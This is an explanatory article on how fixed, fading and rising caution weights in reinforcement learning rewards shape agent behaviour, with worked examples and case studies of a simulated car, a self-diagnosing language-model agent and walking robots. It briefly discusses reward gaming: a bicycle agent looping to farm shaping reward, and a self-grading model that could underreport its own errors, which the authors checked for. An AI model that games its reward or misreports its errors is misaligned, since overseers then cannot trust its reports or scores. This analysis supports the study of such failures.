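# Decaying caution weights: how the balance between task and safety rewards shapes what an agent learns

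## How a weighted sum of task and safety rewards shapes behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a computer system called an agent learns by trial and error. It receives a number, the reward, after each action, and over many attempts a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour so that it collects more reward. Engineers have trained simulated cars, walking robots and language models this way, and they usually want the agent to do its job without causing harm. A common approach is to add a positive reward for doing the job to a negative reward, or penalty, for causing harm. A number called the caution weight sets how large the penalty is for a given amount of harm.

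Designers can keep the caution weight fixed or change it during training. An intuitive plan is to start with a high weight, so that an unskilled agent does little damage, then lower it as the agent gains skill and raise it again if the agent starts to fail. Whether this plan works depends partly on the learning algorithm and partly on the simple arithmetic of weighted sums.

### Policies, rewards and costs

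A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. It maps what the agent observes to either one action or a set of probabilities over the available actions. Training often proceeds in episodes, such as one drive, one walk across a room or one conversation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-length overview, defines the best policy as the one with the largest expected sum of rewards, meaning the average over all chance events in the environment and in the policy itself. The designers' intentions affect which policy is best only through the reward.

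Many algorithms also discount future rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ at 0.99, a collision 100 steps ahead counts only about 37% as much as one now. Discounting therefore shrinks the penalty for harm that comes long after the gain that caused it, whatever the caution weight.

Cost is a measured amount of harm or rule-breaking, such as the number of collisions in an episode, which designers record separately from the task reward. Write R for the task reward that a policy earns in an average episode, C for its average cost and λ for the caution weight. The agent then learns to maximise

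R − λC.

With a caution weight of λ = 3, an extra unit of safety cost raises the total reward only if it brings in more than 3 units of task reward. Some researchers instead use two weights that sum to one, w on the task reward and 1 − w on the safety term. This ranks policies the same way when λ = (1 − w)/w, so λ = 10 corresponds to w = 1/11.

The weighted sum is popular because, with fixed weights, any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise it without modification. The problem is then equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning with one combined reward, as an example in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) illustrates.

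Choosing the weights is hard, and engineers usually do it by trial and error. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) give the example of a reservoir that feeds a hydroelectric plant. The engineers assign a large penalty to floods, a positive reward to power and a smaller penalty to unmet demand for irrigation. They train an agent, watch what it does, change the numbers and train again until the behaviour looks acceptable. Hayes and colleagues call this a "semi-blind manual process" because the engineers see only the policies that their guesses produce. Outcomes also don't change in proportion to the weights, so doubling the reward for power may not double the power generated.

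### Three policies and a falling weight

A small example shows why. Suppose a delivery robot can follow only three policies: stay idle at the depot, drive carefully or drive fast. Task reward is the total value of its deliveries in an episode, and cost is the number of collisions.

| Policy | Task reward | Cost | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 6 | 1 | 6 − λ |
| Fast | 10 | 4 | 10 − 4λ |

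When λ is above 6, both kinds of driving score below zero, so idle has the highest score. Between 6 and 4/3, careful scores highest. Below 4/3, fast scores highest because its extra four units of reward outweigh the penalty for three more collisions. Lowering the weight from 10 to 7 therefore doesn't change the best behaviour, but lowering it from 1.4 to 1.3 quadruples the collisions. If a designer fixes the weight at 7, the robot never leaves the depot, even though careful driving might have been acceptable. Researchers call this failure over-conservatism.

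A schedule is a rule that changes the weight during training, and annealing means changing it gradually. Four schedules are common. A linear schedule subtracts the same amount from the weight after every episode, and an exponential schedule multiplies the weight by the same fraction. A third divides the starting weight by the episode number, so the weight drops steeply at first and then flattens out. A cosine schedule follows half a wave, so the weight falls slowly at the start, quickly in the middle and slowly at the end.

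Each form can have a floor, a lowest value at which the weight stops falling. Without one, all four eventually take the weight to zero or close to it. The linear schedule is the most dangerous to leave running, because the weight passes through zero and turns negative, and the agent is then rewarded for causing harm. A cosine schedule that runs past its planned end raises the weight again. The exponential and one-over-episode schedules never reach zero, but they come so close that the safety reward stops mattering. At a weight of zero, a policy with a task reward of 10.1 and a thousand collisions would score higher than the robot's fast policy.

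In the table below, the weight falls from 10 to 0.5 over 100 episodes, and an ideal learner always uses the best policy for the current weight. The episode number is k. The last two columns give the total collisions over all 100 episodes, first with the weight ending at 0.5 and then with the weight kept at or above 2.

| Schedule | Weight in episode k | Careful from | Fast from | Total cost | Total cost, floor of 2 |
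|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 − 0.095k | 43 | 92 | 85 | 58 |
| Exponential | 10 × 0.05^(k/100) | 18 | 68 | 182 | 83 |
| One over episode | 10/k, held at 0.5 from episode 20 | 2 | 8 | 378 | 99 |
| Cosine | 0.5 + 4.75 × (1 + cos(πk/100)) | 45 | 81 | 116 | 56 |

Under all four schedules, the robot goes through the same behaviours in the same order and, without the higher floor, ends up driving fast. The schedules differ in how long each stage lasts. Under the one-over-episode schedule, the robot idles for only one episode and drives carefully for six, so the schedule barely delays the fast policy. Under the linear schedule, the robot stays at the depot for 42 episodes and drives fast only in the last nine.

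A floor of 2 changes the robot's final policy. At that weight careful scores 4, fast scores 2 and idle scores 0, so the robot becomes careful and stays careful under every schedule. Any floor between 4/3 and 6 would have this effect. A floor of 1 would leave the final policy unchanged, and a floor of 7 would keep the robot idle permanently. The thresholds of 4/3 and 6 depend on the rewards and costs of policies that the agent has not yet learned, so a designer who sets the floor before training has to guess them.

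### When no weight selects the compromise

Suppose the streets are more crowded, and careful driving now earns a task reward of only 2 at the same cost of 1. Its score becomes 2 − λ, which beats idle only if λ is below 2 and beats fast only if λ is above 8/3. No value of λ meets both conditions, so careful is never the best behaviour. As λ falls, the best behaviour switches directly from idle to fast at λ = 2.5, where both score 0 and careful scores −0.5.

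Careful driving is still a reasonable choice for someone who can tolerate one collision but not four. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, which keeps several rewards separate, this policy is on the Pareto front, meaning that no alternative does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The idle policy is safer but earns less, and the fast policy earns more but does more harm.

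The weighted sum misses careful because careful lies below the straight line from idle to fast on a graph with cost on the horizontal axis and task reward on the vertical axis. At a cost of 1, the line passes through a task reward of 2.5, while careful earns only 2. Maximising the weighted sum is like sliding a ruler, tilted according to λ, down from the top of the graph until it touches a policy. Whatever the tilt, the ruler touches idle or fast before it reaches a point in the dent between them. Hayes and colleagues give the general rule that weighted sums find only policies on the convex hull, the outer edge that remains after bridging every dent with a straight line.

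Experiments show the same gap. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compared methods on Deep-Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine can collect a small treasure quickly or spend longer reaching a bigger one. In a version whose front has such dents, learners that used a weighted sum with 11 different weight settings left large parts of the front uncovered. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of trade-offs in memory and never adds the rewards together, found most of the solutions. However, the Chebyshev method, which combines rewards in a non-linear way and can in principle reach into a dent, also left considerable gaps. Both it and the weighted sum lost some solutions they had found earlier in training. Some of the shortfall therefore probably came from the learning process rather than the shape of the front.

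The geometric argument also depends on which policies are available. If the robot may choose at random, it can drive fast in a quarter of its episodes and stay idle in the rest. It then averages a task reward of 2.5 at a cost of 1, which beats careful driving outright. Random mixing fills in every dent in the Pareto front this way. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy once random policies are allowed, and *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar result to justify training on a weighted sum.

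Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* that fixed weights provably fail on non-convex Pareto fronts. They consider this problem critical for language models because a model's results depend on its parameters in a highly non-linear way. That non-linearity can make a good policy hard to find, but it does not by itself make the set of achievable average rewards non-convex. Their claim of proof therefore holds only where random mixtures of policies are unavailable.

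An average can also be the wrong measure. The robot that mixes idle and fast has four collisions on one day in four, while the careful robot has one collision every day. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter. If the employer is flexible, arriving early on some days makes up for arriving late on others, but if the employer fines every late arrival, the commuter has to be on time every day. For the reservoir, they also rule out any policy that might open the gates and flood the town, however good its average. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), an essay on reinforcement learning with limits, adds that random choices are hard to explain or answer for in applications such as autonomous driving. The missing compromise is therefore a loss when safety means that no single episode may go badly.

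### Why the path matters if the last weight decides

In every episode, the ideal learner in the example has the best policy for the current weight. Its final policy therefore depends only on the last weight, so starting at 10 and ending at 0.5 produces the same robot as training at 0.5 throughout. If real learners worked like this, a schedule could not make the finished agent any safer.

A decaying schedule could still reduce the harm done during training. The ideal learner would have had 400 collisions over 100 episodes at a constant weight of 0.5, against 85 with the linear schedule. This may be reason enough to use a schedule for a physical robot or an agent that deals with real customers, but fewer collisions have no value in a simulator, where they hurt nobody.

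Real learners also differ from the ideal one because they know only what they have tried. During the 42 episodes in which the linear schedule favours idling, the robot gathers almost no experience of driving. When the weight drops below 6, careful driving becomes the best policy, but the robot has no skill at it, and its first attempts may each cause far more than one collision. A high starting weight can thus postpone the dangerous period of learning without shortening it. A lower starting weight, or one that still leaves some safe way of practising, would let the robot build skill while the penalty for harm is still high.

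If an algorithm records only the combined reward, everything it learned at a weight of 10 is out of date at a weight of 5. Multi-objective methods of the kind Hayes and colleagues survey keep a separate estimate for each objective, so they can re-evaluate old experience when the weight changes.

Finally, a learner can get stuck, because most algorithms improve a policy in small steps and do not compare every possible policy at once. Suppose that on the crowded streets, where careful driving earns 2, the robot can get from idle to fast only by way of careful driving. The weight falls from 10 to a floor of 2.2, where fast scores 1.2, idle scores 0 and careful scores −0.2. Fast is the best policy, but a little driving lowers the idle robot's score, so it stays at the depot. If the weight had instead risen from zero to 2.2, the robot would already be driving fast and would continue to do so.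 Between weights of 2 and 8/3, the final behaviour depends on whether the weight rose or fell to reach that range.

Lu and colleagues provide some evidence that the path of training matters, from language models rewarded for accuracy, brevity and clarity in answers to maths problems. One of their methods keeps the balance between the three objectives fixed but multiplies the whole reward by a factor of between 0.5 and 2, which is higher when the latest update has produced a new best compromise. This doesn't change which policy is best for that balance, so any difference in results must come from the course of training.

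With a basic algorithm called REINFORCE and weights that favoured accuracy, the method raised average accuracy from 78.9% to 80.5% and slightly improved the other two measures. With equal weights, accuracy fell from 79.8% to 78.8%. These effects are small and go in both directions, so they are weak support for this particular method. None of the three objectives concerns safety.

### A limit in place of a price

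Designers often find it easier to say how much harm they will accept than to put a price on it. The constrained form of the problem lets them do so. It asks for the policy that

maximises R, subject to C ≤ d,

where d is the safety budget, the most cost the agent may incur per episode or on average. With a budget of 1 and no random mixing, the constrained form selects careful driving on the crowded streets, which no weight could do. It also selects careful driving in the original example, without anyone having to know that the right weights lie between 4/3 and 6.

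A budget can apply to the finished policy alone or to everything the agent does while learning. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims for the stricter goal of keeping every policy the agent runs during training within its limits. A high caution weight penalises violations heavily but cannot guarantee this. Designers can also start with a strict budget and loosen it later.

Budgets and weights are closely related. In the original example, with a budget of 2 and random mixing allowed, the best plan is to drive fast in one third of episodes and carefully in the rest. This gives an average task reward of 7⅓ at an average cost of exactly 2. Each further unit of budget, up to 4, would add 4/3 to the task reward, and 4/3 is also the weight at which the best policy changes from careful to fast. Economists call this rate a shadow price, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For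 Economics* (2026) describes the same interpretation of weights in constrained reinforcement learning.

Fixing the weight at the shadow price and training as usual fails, because at λ = 4/3 careful and fast both score 4⅔, and so does every mixture of the two. The combined reward is no higher for the one-third mixture than for any other, and a learner that always drives fast would score just as well while breaking the budget. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays at random, every strategy wins equally often on average, but only random play is safe once the opponent can respond.

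*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that maximizing a fixed weighted sum will solve a constrained problem, and gives a minimal example. An agent starts on the left with probability 3/4 and on the right otherwise. Starting on the right earns one point of reward and one point of safety. From the left, the agent can stay and earn nothing, or move, which gains one point of reward and loses one point of safety. If average safety must not fall below zero, the best policy on the left is to stay with probability 2/3. For any fixed weighted sum, a standard algorithm can find an optimal policy that is deterministic, but no deterministic policy solves the constrained problem.

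Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same obstacle in an everyday task where a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a point between them. Choosing at random between the two available moves at every step solves the problem, but no fixed combination of rewards can ensure that a learner adopts this policy. They proved that the robot does meet the requirements over time if the weight keeps rising when it falls short of a requirement and falling when it exceeds one. The robot meets them by switching between policies, so the policy in use at any one moment can't be kept as the solution.

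### The classical penalty method runs the other way

Mathematicians have long replaced constraints with penalties, and they usually increase the penalty's weight over time. The classical penalty method replaces a constrained problem with a series of unconstrained ones. Each adds a penalty that is zero when the solution satisfies the constraint and grows with the size of the violation. After solving one problem, the method increases the penalty coefficient, for example tenfold, and starts the next search from the previous solution.

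If x must be at least 1, x² is smallest at x = 1. Replacing that constraint with a penalty of p times the squared shortfall moves the solution to x = p/(1 + p), which is 0.5 for p = 1, about 0.91 for p = 10 and about 0.99 for p = 100. All of these solutions violate the constraint, but by less as p grows. The coefficient p starts low because very large penalties make the problem numerically harder to solve, and the solution for a smaller p provides a good starting point for the next. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) brought a similar procedure into reinforcement learning. Its algorithm updates the policy quickly and raises the penalty weight λ slowly until the cost is within the budget.

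Early violations are harmless in a calculation on paper, because nobody acts on x = 0.5. An agent does act on its policies during training, which is the main argument for starting with a high caution weight. The penalty method ends with the limit almost fully enforced, whereas a decaying caution weight ends at its floor, so the final policy respects the limit only if that floor is high enough.

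## Penalties that fade away: a simulated car and a language-model agent

McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, ran an early, direct test of a decaying caution weight. They rewarded a simulated car partly for driving and partly for avoiding situations that make human drivers nervous, and in one experiment they let the second reward fade. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *My FAULT*, applied a fading penalty to language models that carry out household and shopping tasks in text. Both fading terms work as warnings about actions that are likely to spoil the outcome. A separate task reward, positive or negative, depends on the outcome itself and remains after the warning has gone.

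### A reward trained on drivers' pulses

A crash comes some time after the steering mistake behind it, so a car that learns only from crashes has to work out which earlier actions caused the crash. Human drivers get an earlier signal. When a person is startled or afraid, the body diverts blood from the extremities to the muscles and vital organs, and the pulse at the fingertip weakens. In one of McDuff and Kapoor's recordings, a driver swerved around an obstacle and hit a wall, and the driver's pulse began to weaken before the impact.

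Four licensed drivers steered a car through a maze of walls and ramps in AirSim, a driving simulator, for about 20 minutes each with a pulse sensor on one finger. McDuff and Kapoor then trained one neural network per driver to predict the strength of the pulse, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the image in front of the driver. The networks' typical error was between 0.10 and 0.19 on the last quarter of each recording, which was held out from training. They predicted a weak pulse when the car was close to a wall or turning in a tight space. McDuff and Kapoor used the first driver's network for the driving experiments. It had the largest error of the four, but they report similar results with the others.

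The network's output became the safety term in a weighted sum:

r̂ = λr + (1 − λ)r̃,

where r is the task reward and r̃ is the predicted pulse strength. In this formula λ multiplies the task reward, so a high λ means little caution. The caution weight is 1 − λ, and it is easiest to read as a share of the total: at λ = 0.25, caution makes up 75% of the mix.

The car learned by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the future reward each action will bring. It received camera images and chose among a fixed set of steering angles. McDuff and Kapoor gave it three tasks: keeping its speed up, getting far from its starting point, and reaching a goal worth 10 points. In all three, a collision ended the episode with a task reward of −10.

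They first tried fixed weights and averaged the results over 10 runs. On every task, the car learned faster from a mixture of the two rewards than from either alone. The best mixture differed between tasks, but values around λ = 0.25 did well. When caution dominated, the car avoided collisions by barely moving, like the delivery robot that never leaves its depot. With no pulse reward, it took longer to learn to avoid collisions.

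### What the fading reward achieved

In the fading version, McDuff and Kapoor set λ = 1 − 1/N, where N is the episode number, so the caution share follows the one-over-episode schedule, 1/N, without a floor. They compared this version with the best fixed weight, λ = 0.25, on the speed task. The car with the fading reward had longer episodes, meaning it drove for longer before hitting something. They attribute this to the car optimising for safety at first and so quickly learning not to crash.

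The schedule's arithmetic makes this explanation doubtful. The two formulas give the values in the table. The effective penalty for a crash is 10 points multiplied by λ.

| Episode | Caution share, fading | Caution share, fixed | Crash charge, fading | Crash charge, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 75% | 0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 25% | 75% | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10% | 75% | 9 | 2.5 |
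| 100 | 1% | 75% | 9.9 | 2.5 |

From the second episode on, the pulse reward made up a smaller share of the fading car's reward than of the fixed car's. Over the first 100 episodes, the fading car's shares add up to the equivalent of about five episodes rewarded by the pulse alone, against 75 for the fixed car. If a strong early pulse reward were what prevented crashes, the fixed car should have had the advantage after episode 1.

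The schedule faded out a warning about crashes but increased the penalty for an actual crash. The 10-point crash penalty is part of the task reward, so it rose from zero to almost its full value, while the fixed car's penalty never exceeded a quarter of the full value. The reward for speed grew in the same proportion, so this doesn't prove that the crash penalty made the difference.

The schedule looks better when compared with the car that had no pulse reward. After 50 episodes the fading car's reward was at least 98% task reward, yet its episodes were longer than those of the best fixed mixture, which in turn beat the car without a pulse reward. The cautious start may have had a lasting effect, or a caution share of a few per cent may be enough, in which case a fixed weight of that size would have done equally well. McDuff and Kapoor did not report a run with so small a fixed weight.

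The learning algorithm may also have made caution fade more slowly than the formula specified. Deep Q-learning normally stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of rewards that change during training, points out that a stored reward reflects the moment the agent collected it. If the car's memory held the combined reward, scores from the cautious early episodes would have kept shaping its behaviour after the formula had reduced the weight on caution to almost nothing.

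Episode length is also an imperfect measure of safety because a slow car takes longer to reach a wall. On the distance task, episodes did not get longer with training, which McDuff and Kapoor attribute to the car travelling faster as well as further. Collisions per kilometre might have ranked the cars differently. Because of this, and because the comparison covered only one task and one fixed weight, the experiment is suggestive evidence that a fading warning can help, but weak evidence that the fading itself was responsible.

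### When a temporary reward leaves the best policy unchanged

There is still a good argument for fading this kind of warning. The pulse reward is dense, meaning it gives the car information at every step. A beginner needs this because it can't yet tell which situations lead to crashes. Once the car is skilled enough to tell, the warning adds little and its errors begin to matter, since it penalises narrow passages that the car could take safely.

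The quality of the warning matters too. When McDuff and Kapoor replaced the pulse network with a simple formula based on the distance to the nearest wall, the car earned less task reward and had shorter episodes. They suggest that the network had captured more of the context, such as the danger of turning at high speed.

A shaping reward is an extra reward added to help an agent learn, and a badly chosen one can change what the agent ends up doing. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, recall an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal. It learned to ride in a loop and collect the shaping reward repeatedly.

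Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping reward that avoids this problem. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Suppose that open road has a potential of 0 and a spot beside a wall has a potential of −2. Driving up to the wall costs the car 2γ. Driving away again pays 2, and because this payment comes one step later, discounting reduces its value to 2γ. The charge and the payment cancel, so the car can't gain by going around in circles.

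The same cancellation happens over a whole episode of T steps. Each state's potential enters once as the car arrives and once, with the opposite sign, as it leaves, so the discounted total is

γ^T Φ(final state) − Φ(first state).

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that in tasks that end, the final state must have a potential of zero. The total then depends only on where the car started, so it is the same for every policy and cannot change which policy is best.

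Under this rule, a crash has zero potential because it ends the episode, so a car that drives up to the wall and hits it gets back the 2 points it lost on the approach. The shaping reward therefore penalizes the car one step earlier but doesn't increase the total penalty for crashing. Only the −10 in the task reward makes crashing worse than stopping.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that, for several common learning algorithms, adding a potential-based shaping reward has the same effect as changing the agent's initial value estimates. The reward gives the agent a head start that matters less as it gathers experience, so no schedule is needed to phase it out.

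Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the task. The pulse reward is one of these other kinds. The car receives it for every calm moment and never loses it later, so a car that hardly moves can keep collecting it. This reward remains part of what the car is trying to maximise if its weight is fixed, but drops out if the weight fades to zero.

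Fading can also break a reward that was harmless before. If the weight on a potential-based reward halves between the car's approach to the wall and its retreat, the car pays 2γ and gets back only γ. Bahrpeyma gives the remedy, which is to attach the weight to the potential and not to the finished reward:

γw′Φ(s′) − wΦ(s),

where w is the weight when the agent leaves s and w′ the weight when it arrives at s′. A weight that changes only between episodes avoids the difficulty because it stays constant from the first step of each episode to the last.

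Behboudian and colleagues developed a method for advice that doesn't fit the potential-based form. Their agent learns the value of its actions from the task reward alone and keeps a separate estimate of what the advice recommends. It adds the two to choose an action, with a weight on the advice that falls linearly to zero. The agent still learned the shortest route in a tiny grid world when the advice led away from the goal. Of the four decay lengths they tried, the shortest, 5 episodes, worked best with bad advice, and the longest, 50 episodes, worked best with good advice. The best decay length therefore depends on how good the advice is, which a designer may not know in advance.

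These guarantees apply to the best policy for the task reward. That is enough for the car because its task reward penalizes collisions, but it would not be enough for a delivery robot whose task reward counts only parcels, since the robot's best policy without a safety term is to drive fast. A designer can safely remove a penalty that warns the agent about harm once the agent has learned from it, if the rest of the reward still penalizes the harm itself.

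### A language model that diagnoses its own errors

FAULT, a method from Zhu and colleagues, uses a fading penalty to solve a problem in training language models on long tasks. One of its test environments, ALFWorld, has text-based household tasks, such as heating a tomato and putting it on a side table. The model gets 10 points if it succeeds within 30 steps and nothing otherwise.

FAULT builds on group-relative training, which samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the attempts in a group succeed, or all fail, they have the same score and the model learns nothing from the outcome. This happened in 59% to 64% of the groups of eight in Zhu and colleagues' preliminary ALFWorld runs. Even in a mixed group, the final score doesn't show which step of a failed attempt went wrong.

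To get more information from each attempt, the model reads its own transcript and the outcome, then lists its errors. For each error, it gives a type from a fixed table, the step where it occurred and an exact quotation from that step. A program discards the entry if the quotation isn't in that step. Before this stage, Zhu and colleagues had trained the model to reproduce diagnoses that a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had made of a set of earlier attempts.

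FAULT then sets a price for each type of error. It compares successful and failed attempts at the same task and estimates how strongly each type goes together with failure. The most damaging type gets a price of 1, and types that show no link with failure get 0. An attempt's error score S is roughly the total price of its errors divided by its number of steps, and its penalty is

P = min(λS, 9).

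λ is, as usual, the weight on a penalty. The method divides the penalty among the steps where the errors occurred.

The weight λ stays constant at a moderate value during a warm-up period, then follows half a cosine wave from its peak to zero. For the larger of two models on ALFWorld, λ was 26.5 during warm-up, then jumped to about 79.5 and fell to zero at the 160th and last update. An attempt with one error counted in full every 20 steps has a score of about 0.05, so it would lose about 1.3 points during warm-up and 4 at the peak.

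The 9-point cap on penalties means that a successful attempt keeps at least 1 of its 10 points, however many errors the model finds in it. A failed attempt can't score above zero. When FAULT compares whole attempts, every step of a success therefore ranks above every step of a failure. FAULT also compares steps that began from similar situations, and there this ranking isn't guaranteed. The cap took effect in only 56 of 20,480 attempts.

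A model that grades itself could raise its score by reporting fewer errors. To avoid rewarding this directly, Zhu and colleagues exclude the diagnosis text from the reinforcement learning update. The same network acts and diagnoses, so training on actions could still have changed the diagnoses indirectly. To check for this, they compared diagnoses from 17 saved versions of the model with the stronger model's original diagnoses. The share of errors in those reference diagnoses that the model also found, judged by broad category, rose from 66% to 71% during training. This is some evidence that the model did not learn to underreport its errors.

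### Results with and without the fading

Zhu and colleagues compared FAULT with three other methods. GRPO, the best-known form of group-relative training, uses only the final outcome. GiGPO adds comparisons between attempts that passed through the same situation. SEED has the model write down lessons from finished attempts and then learn from them. The table shows results in per cent for the larger, four-billion-parameter model. The GRPO and GiGPO runs began from the same diagnosis-trained model as FAULT. WebShop is a simulated online shop where the model must find and buy a product that matches a description.

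| Method | ALFWorld tasks completed | WebShop average score | WebShop exact purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.6 | 82.2 | 66.4 |
| GiGPO | 80.6 | 83.5 | 68.0 |
| SEED | 84.3 | 86.2 | 74.2 |
| FAULT | 91.0 | 88.5 | 71.5 |

FAULT had the highest success rate on ALFWorld and the highest average score on WebShop, but SEED made more exactly correct purchases. Zhu and colleagues think this is partly because they trained FAULT on a score that gives credit for partial matches. On question answering with a search tool, where an episode has at most four steps, FAULT scored 43.8%, below both GRPO and GiGPO. This fits the method's purpose, since a short episode leaves little doubt about which step went wrong. Each result comes from a single training run.

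These comparisons test the method as a whole. The closest test of the schedule itself is a version of FAULT with a constant λ, which completed 79.1% of the ALFWorld tasks, about 12 points fewer than the full method. Another version with a constant λ, which took its diagnoses from a frozen copy of the model, completed 82.8%. A version that kept the fading λ but used fixed penalty amounts for errors and no cap completed 89.6%.

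The fading penalty appears to have added about 10 points, but Zhu and colleagues warn that the runs are not matched controls. The full method and the version with fixed prices come from later runs than the two versions with a constant penalty, so any other change between the earlier and later runs could account for some of the gap. The appendices contain no pair of runs that differ only in the schedule.

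There is reason to expect fading to help here, because the diagnoses are useful but often wrong about the details. In a sample of 300 failed attempts, only 82 had the heaviest penalty on the exact step that an independent language model considered decisive. In one successful attempt, the agent tried three times to heat a tomato without effect, then examined it and found it still cold. Most of the penalty fell on the three failed tries at heating, but a tenth fell on the examination, which rescued the task. A permanent penalty would keep discouraging checks like this one.

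The bad habits did not return as the penalty faded. The share of steps in which the model gave a valid command that had no effect fell from 3.0% to 1.7% during training, while under GRPO it rose from 2.6% to 3.8%. But this was a short trial, because the penalty still separated most groups of attempts until about update 120, became negligible for most of them only in the last 20 updates, and reached zero only when training stopped. It is unknown whether the improvement would have lasted through a long period without any penalty.

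FAULT penalises task errors rather than harm. Searching the same cupboard twice, for example, wastes a step but hurts nobody, and the task reward already discourages it. The rule for setting penalties would also fail as a safety measure in its present form, because it penalises only behaviour associated with task failure. If a shortcut injured a bystander but helped the model finish on time, its penalty would be zero.

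## Walking robots: penalties that start small and grow

Engineers who train walking robots often increase the caution weight during training, unlike the rewards for the simulated car and the language-model agent, which fade. They start with small penalties, or none, and increase them as the robot learns to walk, because robots that face the full penalties from the start tend to learn to stand still.

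### The robot that stood still

ANYmal is a four-legged robot about the size of a medium dog, with a motor at each of its 12 joints. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues trained neural networks in simulation to control it, then ran them on the real robot. In the main task, the robot had to move and turn at commanded speeds. Penalties discouraged high torque (the turning force of the motors), fast joint movement, slipping or dragging feet, a tilted body and abrupt changes in torque.

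The robot moved unnaturally when the penalties on torque and joint speed were low, and stood still when they were high. A robot that can't yet walk earns little reward from its first clumsy steps and is penalized for each one, so a small policy change toward walking lowers its score. The delivery robot on the crowded streets stayed at its depot for the same reason.

Hwangbo and colleagues solved this with a curriculum, meaning training that starts with an easier version of the problem and makes it harder. They multiplied the penalties by a curriculum factor k_c and updated it after every training iteration j:

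k_c,j+1 = (k_c,j)^k_d.

The factor started at k₀ = 0.3, and k_d was 0.997. Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power slightly below 1 makes it slightly larger, so the factor climbs towards 1 without passing it. It reaches 0.41 after 100 iterations, 0.76 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000.

The starting value k₀ has to be low enough that the robot doesn't settle into standing still, which a designer can check by watching the first hundred iterations. The exponent k_d controls how quickly the factor grows, and Hwangbo and colleagues chose it so that the factor would reach about 0.9 or more by the end of training. They suspect that many other formulas for increasing the factor would work about as well.

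The factor did not change the task terms, which were the errors in speed and turning rate for walking, and the orientation of the body when the robot learned to get up after a fall. The penalty for falling in the walking task also stayed constant. The episode ended with a penalty of 1 if the robot's body hit the ground or a joint went past its limit. The schedule therefore relaxed early caution about effort and style but not about falls. Because the other penalties roughly tripled during training, the penalty for falling was largest relative to them at the beginning.

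Large early penalties can also lead a robot to learn to fall. If the penalty for a speed error has no upper limit, an unskilled robot loses so much at every step that it scores better by falling and ending the episode. Hwangbo and colleagues avoided this by making the penalty a bounded function of the error.

The real ANYmal reached 1.5 metres per second, 25% faster than its previous record, and got up from all nine positions in which the researchers placed it. They gave no figures for a run without the curriculum, so these results don't show how much the growing penalties contributed.

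### Comparisons with and without the curriculum

Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a simpler version for a small, light four-legged robot. Its reward was

r = r_vel − k_c · r_pen,

where r_vel pays for matching the commanded speed and r_pen adds up penalties for slipping, tilting, power use, jerky movement and similar faults. The factor k_c, which plays the part of λ, rose linearly from 0 to 1. At first the robot could move in any way that matched the command, and the penalties then refined its gait.

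They compared training setups in simulation, with three runs of each. Without a curriculum, the robots kept their penalties low but followed the commanded speed poorly, and their results varied more between runs. Robots trained on r_vel alone followed the command very well but did nothing to avoid the behavior the penalties were meant to discourage. The full method gave the best speed tracking while still reducing the penalties. It also delayed rough ground until late in training, and robots that had growing penalties but met rough ground from the start tracked speed poorly too. The runs without a curriculum may have lacked both the growing penalties and the delay, so the growing penalties may not explain the whole gap.

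The final weights still mattered. When Aractingi and colleagues raised the weight on power use from 0 to 4, consumption fell from 17.7 to 10.2 watts, but the speed error rose from 7.9% to 14.5%. With weights above 10, training no longer produced good policies, even with the curriculum.

A more direct test came from Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*. They trained simulated robots, including robot arms and a mobile robot, on

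(1 − w) · task reward + w · behaviour reward,

where the behaviour reward covers qualities such as smoothness and low effort. One group had the final value of w from the start. The other began with w = 0, waited until the task reward stopped improving and then raised w to the same final value over 200,000 steps. Both groups therefore finished with the same reward, and only the path differed.

On four robot-arm tasks with a final w of 0.25, the success rate was 62.1% with the fixed weight and 97.6% with the rising one. The rising weight also increased the average combined reward from 0.282 to 0.349, so the arms had not succeeded merely by ignoring the behaviour terms. For the mobile robot, it increased average success over three final weights from 52.4% to 65.8%. Each setting had only three runs, but these large effects are much better evidence that the path of training matters than the small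 and mixed effects Lu and colleagues found in language models.

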